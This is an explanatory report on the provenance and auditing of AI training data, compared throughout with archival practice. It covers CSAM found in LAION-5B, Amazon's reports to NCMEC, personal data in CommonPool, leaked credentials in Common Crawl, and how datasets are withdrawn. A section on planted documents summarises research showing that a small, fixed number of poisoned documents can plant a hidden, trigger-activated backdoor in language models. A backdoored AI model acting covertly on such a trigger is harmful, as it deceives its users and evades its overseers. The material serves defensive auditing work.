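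The registry meets one of the International Council on Archives' principles by telling users that restrictions exist, but it does not enforce them. Archive staff refuse to fetch a closed box, whereas a developer can read the registry and download the pages anyway. The News/Media Alliance wants entries to include contact details so that developers can ask for a licence, which would make the list more useful. Publishers doubt that Common Crawl always follows its own list, and some have demanded that it delete past crawls. In June 2026, Common Crawl's director wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* that the organisation was still refining the registry (Skrenta, 2026).

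### Asking people first

The AiLECS Lab, a collaboration between Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, has built an image collection system based on continuing consent. The lab develops software to detect images of child sexual abuse but cannot lawfully hold such images, so it plans to train one detector on ordinary pictures of children and another on consensual adult pornography, then look for images that trigger both. Other researchers have usually taken such training pictures from the web. For the pictures of children, the lab runs a campaign, My Pictures Matter, which asks adults to donate photographs of themselves as children.

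1. A web page explains the project and its single purpose, and asks the contributor, who must be over 18, to consent to it. The contributor does not agree to facial recognition or to operational use by the police.
2. The contributor uploads photographs and gives the age, place and decade shown in each. The lab asks for no personal details except an email address.
3. If someone else appears in a picture, the contributor must confirm that this person agrees.
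4. Staff delete unsuitable pictures and tell the contributor. They would report any illegal image to the police before deleting it.
5. The system records consent for the whole donation and for each picture in it, and logs every later change.
6. Contributors can change their minds at any time. One withdrew a single picture after realising that another person in it had not agreed, and the lab deleted it without affecting the rest of the donation.
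7. Researchers do not work on the donations directly. The lab plans to issue them selected editions, with assurances that nobody will use an edition indefinitely.

The last step is a compromise, because researchers need a fixed dataset to repeat each other's experiments, but a fixed dataset still contains pictures that people have since withdrawn. The email address is also a compromise. Collecting less information protects contributors, but if an address stops working, the lab can't ask that person about a new use. The lab also has to take step 3 on trust. People who volunteer photographs are unlikely to represent everyone.

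This system could not supply a pretraining corpus, because nobody has contact details for the writers of 9.7 billion web pages, and many of those writers are dead. But it could work for a site whose members have accounts. Suppose the patient forum has 30,000 members and a fifth of them agree, contributing a fifth of its 1.2 million posts. At 100 words each, those posts would total 24 million words, or about 0.0005% of the final Dolma 3 mix. Adding them would barely affect a general model, but they would be a substantial collection for a separate medical model or for vetted researchers. The people who had been most seriously ill would probably be missing, so a curator would need to record who did not reply.

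Large platforms could ask users for consent more easily than outsiders could, because they can already message their users and store a choice for each post. They have little commercial reason to ask, since many users would probably refuse if the question were clear.

### The case against closing the web

Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the campaign group Public Knowledge and for Creative Commons, argue that technology companies and publishers are both damaging the public stock of knowledge. The companies secure the best data through exclusive contracts, while publishers restrict access for everyone. Macpherson and Tumadóttir expect this to benefit large developers and large rights holders and shut out everybody else. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found evidence of such selective access in robots.txt files. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and others had blocked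 popular AI crawlers but made an exception for OpenAI, with which they had licensing agreements. The American archivists' joint statement opposes this kind of exclusive use, although publishers, unlike archives, have to earn money from their text.

Blocking crawlers also harms preservation. By April 2024, sites that supplied 13.3% of the text in C4's largest domains had blocked Common Crawl, and sites that supplied 3.2% had blocked the Internet Archive, although neither organization trains models. If a newspaper blocks an archive's crawler and later closes, historians may have no copy of its pages.

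Restricting access may also lower the quality of the text that remains available. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample, 55% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against 4% of those rated low. The exact figures depend on ratings from one website, Media Bias/Fact Check. In FineWeb, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. But the proportion of FineWeb that a classifier labelled educational rose slightly after 2022, so the feared general decline in quality had not appeared in that period.

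The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for research and preservation than for models. It supports restricting use rather than collection, as archives do when they accept a file but keep it closed to readers. Common Crawl already stores dated copies of sites' robots.txt files. If site owners adopt the new rule against AI training and stop blocking crawlers by name, Common Crawl could keep their pages for historians, and corpus builders could check the stored file and leave those pages out, although this would not stop a developer who chose not to check.

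## Auditing a finished corpus and finding what got through

Builders must find sensitive pages before they can restrict or remove them. Filters find some, and a dataset audit can find more. In an audit, people, often outsiders, examine the finished dataset. Since 2023, auditors have found child sexual abuse images, passports and working passwords in some of the most widely used web collections.

### How auditors search a corpus

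Auditors usually combine several methods, because each one misses things that another can catch.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a random sample | Common problems, with a known margin of error | Rare items |
| Searching an index | Every document that contains a given word or phrase | Anything the auditor does not think to search for |
| Running a classifier, then checking its hits by hand | Items of a known kind, even in new wording | Whatever the classifier fails to flag |
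| Matching against lists of known illegal files | Copies of files that an authorised body has already identified | New material, and sometimes altered copies |
| Testing the trained model | Signs of what the model learned, even if the corpus is secret | Anything the model did not learn or does not reveal |

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harm, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that people may not go looking for images of child sexual abuse and must report any they come across. Auditors therefore depend on the few organisations authorised to examine such images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

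These organisations keep a list of fingerprints computed from the images they have confirmed, so an auditor can check a dataset against the list without opening an image. A cryptographic fingerprint matches only exact copies. A perceptual fingerprint, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or compressed copies, but it sometimes matches an unrelated picture.

Tests on a trained model are harder to interpret. The builders of CommonPool, a huge set of image URLs with captions, blurred the faces they detected, but models trained on the blurred images still guessed people's race and gender clearly better than chance. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that the builders thought the models were either using clues other than faces or learning from faces the blurring had missed. The test could not show which explanation was right, so someone had to look at the images. A model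 may also have trained on a document that it never reproduces.

### What a random sample can miss

Suppose a share p of the items in a corpus is illegal, and p is one in 5 million. A random sample of n items contains at least one illegal item with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.2% for a sample of 10,000. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, n must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or very nearly 3/p. That is 15 million items, which would take one person 125 years of full-time work to review at a minute each.

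By the same rule, an auditor who finds nothing illegal in 10,000 random items can say with 95% confidence only that the true share is below about 3 in 10,000. A dataset of five billion items could still contain up to about 1.5 million illegal ones.

Random samples are the best way to measure how much of a corpus is affected by common problems such as spam. To find rare, severe material, auditors need to search the parts of the dataset most likely to contain it.

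### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl and released it in 2022. The dataset is a table of about 5.8 billion image addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In 2023 an outsider told the Stanford Internet Observatory that the dataset seemed to contain illegal images and that nobody had acted on the warning. A first sample produced no PhotoDNA matches. Thiel's team then checked the links most likely to lead to such images, refining its selection as matches came in. The team had to be selective because checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken 37 years at the PhotoDNA service's default limit of five requests a second.

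Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) using perceptual and exact matching, a search for images similar to known ones, and classifiers that can recognise images not yet on any list. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The Canadian Centre confirmed matches where it could.

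The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. That is one confirmed image per 5.8 million entries in the whole dataset, so a random sample of 32 million would have included five or six.

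The dataset held more illegal images than the team found, because about 30% of the links they checked were already dead. Thiel roughly guessed that it held two to five times as many. Models trained earlier may have used images that were no longer online by late 2023.

LAION had filtered the dataset before release, using an image-recognition model and a list of keywords. Thiel thinks some of the keywords were badly chosen, since they included legal terms that don't work with such a model. Thiel says LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the data by using fingerprint lists from a child-safety organisation.

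LAION took the dataset offline as soon as it learned of the report, saying it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" (Fortune, 2023). It released a cleaned version in August 2024, after comparing the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints and finding 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION conceded that current filters alone were not reliable enough and urged other builders to use fingerprint lists (LAION, 2024).

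LAION calls the 2,236 links a strict upper bound because many of them are probably dead. But the bound covers only exact copies of images that its partners had already listed, so it excludes resized copies and images that no organisation had yet identified. The lists also varied greatly in usefulness. The Canadian Centre's 14 million fingerprints matched 1,129 links, while 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body, matched 18.

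LAION could do this matching because it had computed an exact fingerprint for every image in early 2023, to detect whether anyone had replaced the picture behind a link. Archivists also keep such fingerprints, to show that a digital file has not changed. LAION used its fingerprints to remove illegal links without opening them.

LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The objection is fair, since earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner. But LAION had its own reasons to check the dataset. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, and 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders acknowledged the risk as early as 2021.

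Other pictures did not show abuse but still did not belong in a training set. Fortune (2024) reports that Human Rights Watch found at least 170 links to photographs and personal details of Brazilian children, taken from personal blogs and social media. LAION says the group reported 399 links to it. LAION found private information behind only some of them, but it removed every one that was in the dataset.

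### Amazon's million reports

Companies can check their own training data before anyone outside sees it. A Bloomberg investigation, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), revealed that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected child sexual abuse images in data it gathered for training during 2025. Amazon removed the images before training and reported them to NCMEC. It filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports NCMEC received that year, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

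Almost all of Amazon's reports turned out to be wrong. In a letter to US senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that its software had flagged 1,098,047 items, of which human reviewers later confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. It gives the number of items scanned only as "billions". If it was five billion, the software wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 4,600, yet it raised about 250 false alarms for every confirmed item.

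Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold. This was sensible for cleaning a corpus, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions makes little difference to a model, but it was a poor way to report crimes. Checking every flagged item for ten seconds would have taken one trained reviewer about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half, and Amazon could easily have paid for that before filing the reports.

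The missing provenance was a bigger problem for investigators. The reports contained almost nothing about where an image came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online, so NCMEC could not get images taken down or help the police find victims. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called the reports "inactionable". Pfefferkorn adds in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reports included neither the file nor its fingerprint.

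Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's defence that it told NCMEC in 2024 it would not have enough information. By April 2026, however, Amazon had supplied web addresses, where available, for the confirmed images, so some record of their origin must have survived or Amazon must have been able to reconstruct it.

The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies tick both for images that AI made and for images found in training data. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, describes how newspapers and senators took Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images, although none of the reports concerned an AI-generated image.

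Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they too had found and reported suspected material in their training data. Anthropic said it scans its data but has had nothing to report, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. McNulty described the volume of AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon as very small, but NCMEC's later figures include more than 12,000 reports of abuse images in training data besides Amazon's. These reports, at least, had enough detail for NCMEC to use.

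### Personal information in CommonPool

CommonPool lists 12.8 billion images. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, the auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of them in April 2025. Those 12.8 million images were too many to look at, so the auditors used software to pick out candidates. One program extracted the text from images, and another searched that text and the captions for names, identity numbers and other personal details. The auditors then checked candidates by hand, because the software often mistook random digits for identity or account numbers.

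The audit found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. It also found a picture of an unconscious child in hospital, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. In 142 cases, an image or caption linked someone's full name to their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. One was a photograph of a named school pupil at a queer event, taken from a news article for which the pupil had been interviewed. The pupil had presumably agreed to appear in the article but not to be included in a training set.

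The résumé count shows how the auditors got from a sample to an estimate. A keyword search returned 3,770 images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The auditors judged 805 of these to be legible and not obviously fake. For 168, they found an online profile or news story that matched the résumé on at least three details, such as job title and graduation year. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the whole dataset. The random error in a count of 168 is about its square root, 13, but the auditors widened the usual margin because they were making several estimates at once, which gave a range of 136,000 to 200,000.

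Even the top of that range is probably too low, since the search was in English and left out people with no public profile. Some of the résumés gave applicants' home addresses, disabilities or children's birth dates.

To test the face blurring, the auditors ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the builders' detector had found none. People confirmed that 854 of these showed real human faces, and most of the rest were drawings. At that rate, the blurring missed faces in between 100 million and 119 million CommonPool images. Most of these faces are under 400 square pixels, so recognising anyone from the face alone would be difficult, but many are clear.

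The builders could have predicted this. They had tested their detector against Rekognition before release and found it less accurate, catching about 91% of faces. Across billions of images, missing the other 9% leaves a very large number of faces unblurred. Blurring also did not remove the data that cameras attach to photographs. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags, and 28.6% of the tags that the auditors re-examined gave exact coordinates. At that rate, some 29 million images in the full dataset reveal exactly where they were taken.

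CommonPool's builders had already acknowledged in their datasheet that it is "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", and they intended the dataset only for academic research. This is more candid than most documentation. But an archivist who thought a collection highly likely to contain passports would keep it closed until someone had checked, whereas users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

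By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked, though all had worked two years earlier. In nearly a fifth of those failures, the website refused access. The audit therefore describes what a developer would have received in 2025, which is less than was available to train a model in 2023.

### Working passwords in Common Crawl

Joe Leon of Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked passwords, scanned a whole Common Crawl snapshot from December 2024 instead of sampling it. The scan, described in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025), used 20 servers to process 400 terabytes and 2.67 billion pages. The software looked for strings shaped like passwords or API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services. It then tried each one and counted only those that still worked.

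The full scan found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages. One key appeared 57,029 times, and 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page. About one page in 970 held a working credential, so checking a random sample of 3,000 pages would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Only the full scan, though, could show how many different credentials there were.

Leon's title overstates the evidence. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains on Common Crawl, but Leon scanned the raw pages. Many of the keys were in the code that displays a page, and text extraction removes most of that code. Dolma 3 includes text from the same snapshot but probably contains few of the keys. A corpus that keeps page code would retain more of them.

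Leon does not blame Common Crawl, whose job is to supply a copy of the public web. That seems right, and redacting the copy would have left the passwords on the live sites. Truffle Security could not realistically persuade some 12,000 website owners to change their keys, so it contacted the companies that had issued the most common ones. Those companies cancelled or replaced several thousand keys, which also made the copies of those keys in every older crawl and corpus useless.

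### What simple counting reveals

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used only counting and searching to run the same 16 analyses on ten corpora. They wanted to give builders comparable facts about what each corpus contains, since documentation usually covers only how the makers assembled it.

Some of the most useful checks were simple. The longest document in both The Pile and RedPajama, another public corpus, is an entire encyclopedia of the social sciences from Books3. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long, because its makers included mathematics problems that had been cut off at that length. About half the documents in RedPajama are exact duplicates. The OSCAR corpus contains 1.8 million copies of one message telling visitors to register.

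The team also searched four corpora for the questions in 82 language model test sets. For 15 sets, at least one corpus contained 5% or more of the questions. RedPajama contained more than half of the questions in eight sets, and every question in one. A model trained on it could score well on those tests from memory. The search matched only exact wording, so it would have missed paraphrased questions.

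Elazar and colleagues looked for personal details by counting strings that fit the pattern of an email address, phone number or IP address. They then read 100 random matches of each type from each corpus to see how many were genuine. The table shows their estimates for five of the corpora.

| Corpus | Email addresses | Genuine, out of 100 | Phone numbers | Genuine, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
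| mC4 (English part) | 201 million | 92 | 4 billion | 66 |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million | 100 | 70.2 million | 94 |
| The Pile | 19.8 million | 43 | 38 million | 65 |
| C4 | 7.6 million | 99 | 19.7 million | 92 |
| LAION-2B-en (captions) | 636,000 | 94 | 1 million | 7 |

The same kind of pattern for finding phone numbers was correct for 94 of 100 matches in RedPajama but only 7 of 100 in LAION's image captions. A builder who reuses a filter therefore can't assume it will be as accurate on a new corpus, and should read 100 matches from that corpus to estimate its accuracy there. The estimate can be off by up to ten percentage points, but it is precise enough to distinguish 94% from 7%.

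The Dolma team, which worked alongside the auditors at the Allen Institute, used the audit results while still assembling its corpus. The audit exposed a bug in the team's first deduplication program, which they could correct before release. The teams behind the older corpora could not make such corrections in time, because developers had already trained models on the data.

### Planted documents

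Some harmful documents reach a corpus because someone planted them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large corpora safer.

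Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Nearly the same number of planted documents worked at every size, even though their share of the largest corpus was about 1/43 of their share of the smallest. Leading models are much larger than these, so the pattern may not hold for them.

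If a corpus grows a hundredfold and the number of planted documents stays the same, a random sample must also grow a hundredfold to have the same chance of including one. Testing the model may not help either, because a tester who does not know the cue that triggers the planted behaviour will probably see normal behaviour.

Source appraisal and provenance are more promising. Limiting a corpus to reviewed sites gives outsiders fewer opportunities to plant pages. If a team finds a planted page, it can use provenance records to check everything else from the same source.

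### Which controls failed

Archives would have avoided some of these failures but not all, because they judge large collections as wholes and can also miss rare items. Some of the failures had several causes, and the table lists the main ones.

| Finding | Control that was missing or failed | Would an archive have failed too? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images in LAION-5B | Weak filter: LAION did not use official fingerprint lists. No later review: public warnings went unheeded for months | Probably at first, if it accepted billions of unopened files. A report from a reader should have led to a review |
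| Photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B | No source appraisal: personal blogs went in with everything else | A web archive that crawled in bulk would have. A curator choosing sites would probably have noticed |
| Amazon's reports without origins | Lost provenance | Probably not. An accession record names the source of each batch, though not of every item |
| Résumés and identity documents in CommonPool | No restriction: anyone could download a dataset that its makers expected to contain them | Partly. Archives close personnel files as a class, but stray copies in a mixed collection could get through |
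| Unblurred faces in CommonPool | Weak filter | Yes. Archives routinely show readers photographs of people who never agreed to it |
| Working passwords in Common Crawl | No later review: few users of the crawl had scanned it for passwords | Yes. A web archive keeps pages as it captured them |
| A copyrighted encyclopedia in The Pile and RedPajama | No source appraisal: the makers accepted Books3 whole | Probably not. Archivists ask who has the right to give them material |
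| Duplicates and test questions in older corpora | No later review before release | Less often for duplicates, which archivists discard during processing. Test questions have no archival parallel |
| Planted documents | No source appraisal | Less often. A forger would have to get the record into an office's or donor's files first, but a skilful forgery could still pass |

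## Removing material after release

By the time auditors found résumés in CommonPool, people had downloaded the dataset and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. Its makers could correct only their own copy. Archivists also have to remove material they accepted years earlier, and they have an agreed procedure for it. Much of that procedure suits datasets, but it assumes that material is gone once the archive removes it.

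### The archival procedure

The 2017 edition of the Society of American Archivists' *Guidelines for Reappraisal and Deaccessioning* sets out a five-stage process for whole collections and for series, which are groups of related records within a collection. The guidelines don't cover weeding, in which staff discard single folders or sheets while sorting a new arrival. Filtering a corpus is also weeding, since it drops pages before anyone outside has the collection. Removing a page after release is closer to deaccessioning, because other people may already have built on it.

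Staff begin with a reason for removing the material. They may want to correct a poor appraisal, reunite a collection split between two institutions, reflect a change in the institution's mission or comply with the law. One legal ground is replevin, a legal action in which an owner recovers property that someone took improperly. Raising money for running costs, pleasing a donor and acting on a personal dislike are not acceptable main purposes.

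To prepare, archivists next reread their collecting policy, or write one if they have none, because they cannot defend a removal without knowing what they meant to collect. They also need a public policy that names who may approve a removal, which methods of disposal are acceptable and how the archive may spend the proceeds of a sale. Then they decide which collections to review and get approval from the institution's administration.

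During reappraisal, staff gather everything that explains why the archive took the collection, including letters from the donor, accession logs, records of use, and the collecting policy in force at the time. They then establish who owns it, which a signed deed of gift normally settles. Without one, staff can write to the donor or the heirs, preferably by registered post so that the receipt proves they tried, or claim the material under a state's abandoned property law. If nobody knows where a collection came from, they can suspend the process or publish a notice in a local newspaper before claiming title.

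A standing committee often makes the final decision to retain, defer or remove a collection. Retaining a neglected collection obliges the archive to catalogue it. Deferring means reviewing the collection again within one to five years, and the Society warns against using deferral as an excuse to do nothing. Removing a collection leads to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it suits | What the archive must do |
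|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another repository | Usually the best option, because the public keeps access | Disclose the condition and restrictions, and send copies of the file on the collection |
| Return to the donor or originating office | The donor owns the material, or the agreement requires it, or nobody else wants it | Explain the decision tactfully and normally pay for shipping |
| Sale | Published books, stamps and other collectibles without research value | Write a policy on the use of the proceeds first, and weigh the risk of public criticism |
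| Destruction | The law requires it, or the material is contaminated, decayed, private or duplicated | Be open with donors and the public that it is happening |

Whatever the outcome, staff keep the correspondence, minutes and forms permanently. They delete the catalogue entry and destroy the inventories that readers use, but keep a master copy for themselves. They keep information about what happened to the collection easily accessible and avoid reusing its number. In the last stage, evaluation, they compare the results with the original goals and report any surprises and obstacles.

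The Society is now revising the guidelines. The 2017 text defines reappraisal as identifying material that no longer merits a place in the archives, although one of its guiding principles is that reappraisal does not always lead to removal. Michels (2025), in *Standards Committee*, reports that the subcommittee in charge found the existing advice clear and reasonable, so it concentrated on restructuring the text to show that removal is only one possible outcome. The new version is also meant to reflect newer practices such as reparative description, in which archivists rewrite catalogue entries that demean the people they describe.

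The Society of American Archivists (SAA) invited comments on the draft until 15 May 2026. The SAA Council could not have adopted the final text at its May meeting, which ended on 13 May, and *SAA Council May Meeting Highlights* (2026) lists no such decision. The SAA's page for the standard gives May 2017 as the date of the latest revision, so the 2017 procedure still applies.

### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

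When an archive destroys a box of letters, the letters are usually gone, but a dataset maker who deletes a file after release has deleted only one copy. Returning the material also means little, because the owner of a web page never lost it. Most removals from datasets are therefore a form of destruction, though nobody can destroy every copy.

In 2019, after criticism over privacy, Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a set of campus surveillance videos, and Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third one. They found that researchers had kept using the two withdrawn datasets in hundreds of papers. Copies were still available on file-sharing sites, as were derived datasets, such as one made of images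 of individual people cropped from the Duke videos.

Vague announcements made this easier. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that a former employee had run the site, which gave researchers no reason to stop using the photographs. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a much clearer explanation when it withdrew Tiny Images, a set of 80 million small pictures, in 2020. The set's creators said that it contained offensive labels and images and was too large to check by hand, and they asked anyone with a copy to delete it. Even so, researchers kept using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, popular test sets that other researchers had picked out of Tiny Images and relabelled. The relabelling probably removed most of the offensive labels, so keeping the test sets may have been reasonable, but nobody had to decide this formally.

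*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure with six elements. These overlap with the archivists' stages, except where they concern people who already have the data.

| Element | What the makers settle | Archival counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The harm or legal problem that led to the withdrawal | Rationale |
| Mitigation of impact | How to carry out the withdrawal and limit its effects on users | Transfer, so that access continues elsewhere |
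| Appeal | How users can object | None, although donors can negotiate |
| Timeline | When each step takes effect | Deferral has a date, other steps do not |
| Protocol after withdrawal | Who may still consult the dataset, and for what | Master copy and permanent file |
| Publication checks | How journals and conferences catch papers that use it | None |

Luccioni and colleagues also wanted a central repository to track changes and withdrawals, because a notice on the makers' own page reaches only people who return to it. Rondina, Hutiri and their colleagues rarely found corrections or withdrawal plans in dataset documentation, which suggests that few makers have adopted anything similar.

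### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION's response to the Stanford report is the best test of the archival procedure on a web-scale dataset. LAION took LAION-5B offline, along with an earlier, smaller set, LAION-400M. It released the cleaned version of LAION-5B as Re-LAION-5B.

| Archival step | What LAION did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Withdrew the dataset because it contained links to illegal images | Yes |
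| Review of policy | Had a zero-tolerance rule for illegal content, but earlier public warnings had led to no review | Partly |
| Approval | Decided for itself, as the publisher, and acted at once | Yes |
| Gathering data | Matched its stored fingerprints against 16.2 million from child-safety organisations | Yes, after the withdrawal |
| Ownership | Owned the table of links but none of the images | Does not fit |
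| Decision | Closed everything for eight months, then removed 2,236 links and kept most of the rest | Yes |
| Outcome | Deleted the links, since nobody may lawfully transfer or sell such material | Yes, for its own copy |
| Permanent record | Published the number of links, the partners and the method | Yes, in a limited form |
| Evaluation | Published lessons for other builders, without measuring how many old copies remained in use | Partly |

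LAION reversed the usual archival order by closing the dataset first and reappraising it afterwards. That is the only defensible order for illegal material, and an archivist who found such images in a box would also close the box before writing to a committee. The long closure inconvenienced researchers using the dataset for harmless purposes. But a shorter one would have meant less checking, and the 2,236 links made up only about one in every 2.6 million in the dataset.

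The procedure fits worst on ownership. LAION could only remove its link to an image; it could not take the image off the web or decide who should have it. Stanford's researchers had meanwhile passed the addresses they found to the child-protection organisations, which could press the websites to remove the pictures. For a dataset of links, it is therefore more useful to ask who can act on the original than who owns it.

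LAION had let anyone download the tables, so it had no list of holders to notify. Some users had also downloaded the pictures, and removing links from a new version of the tables did not delete those copies. LAION published metadata for identifying which entries to drop, but users who had not heard of it or did not care kept their copies unchanged.

The models were harder to deal with. Thiel recommended ending distribution of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months, until its publisher, Runway, deleted it the week LAION released the clean dataset. Runway told the Associated Press that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained, and gave no safety reason. Another account soon hosted a mirror. Runway's removal achieved very little by the standard of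 the guidelines, because it gave users no reason to stop using the model and they could switch to an identical copy.

### Books3 and BookCorpus

Books3 held about 197,000 books from a pirate library, and EleutherAI included it in The Pile in 2020. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for publishers and other rightsholders, persuaded the site hosting Books3 to remove it. The official copy of The Pile also went offline, including the parts to which nobody had objected. An archivist would have separated the disputed series and kept the rest open. Volunteers did this later, and one posted an edition on Hugging Face without Books3 and four other parts. Full copies of The Pile also survive.

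BookCorpus was withdrawn with much less explanation. Researchers in Toronto and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled it in 2015 from what they counted as 11,038 books on Smashwords, a site for self-published authors. Google used it to train BERT, and OpenAI used it to train its first GPT model. The makers later stopped distributing it and advised people to collect their own version from Smashwords. This protected the makers, but it did not help the authors because every new collector would copy their books again.

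After BookCorpus was withdrawn, the material returned inside another corpus, the Pile, which includes BookCorpus2, a larger set from the same source. Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined a surviving copy of the original for *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning* and found only 7,185 different books, many with notices that forbade redistribution. If the makers had kept a public file with the reason for the withdrawal, the next collectors would at least have known about those notices.

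### The dispute over Common Crawl

Removing material is most effective at the source. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70% to 90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. If it removes a page from its archive, corpora later built from that archive will not contain the page.

In November 2025 *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, which found that Common Crawl's archives contained millions of articles from newspapers and magazines. The publications included the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl had agreed to remove *New York Times* articles and had confirmed a similar request from the Danish Rights Alliance, but Tobitt reports that Reisner found material from both still available.

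Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), which denied that it had lied to publishers and explained how it handles removal requests. The organisation stores pages in WARC files, which it treats as unchangeable because editing them after publication would break their integrity. It therefore filters the addresses in those requests out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. Skrenta wrote that a "no captures" search result reflects how the index works, not what the archive holds.

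The Society of American Archivists defines deaccessioning as removing material from both intellectual and physical custody, which roughly means from the catalogue and from the shelves. Common Crawl removes pages from its index but leaves them in the snapshot files. That may stop a casual user, but a corpus builder who processes whole snapshots, as the Allen Institute did with 104 of them, downloads the files without consulting the index and still receives the hidden pages.

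The technical objection also looks weaker than Skrenta suggests. Each page in these files is a separately compressed record at a known position, so a program could overwrite one page with filler of the same length without moving the others. The file's fingerprint would change, but Common Crawl could publish the new one with the reason. Cost is a better objection, because one newspaper's pages are scattered across a great many files. If the archive holds ten petabytes and 100 machines can each rewrite 100 megabytes a second, rewriting everything would take about 12 days, before any checking. That is a serious expense for a small nonprofit, but one pass could handle a whole year's requests.

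Publishers increased the pressure on Common Crawl in April 2026, when the News/Media Alliance demanded, among other things, that it remove content from its archive whenever a publisher asks (*News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*). Twenty publishers had joined that effort, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

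In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training* lists the Associated Press, NPR and Fox among the group's members. Tobitt reports that the group's lawyers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting, keeping or sharing members' protected content and delete what it already had. They also said that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying, then, after long delays, said that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The lawyers are considering whether such statements amount to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter, and Common Crawl later released its July crawl of 2.14 billion pages.

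Skrenta argues for keeping the files so that the public has a shared historical record of the web. Tori Noble, writing on the technology news site Techdirt, defends automated crawling partly because it lets nonprofits preserve old copies of websites. Also on Techdirt, Karl Bode reports that more than 340 American local news sites now limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories, often in places with little other local journalism. If those sites close, crawls made before the restrictions may be among the few remaining copies of their stories.

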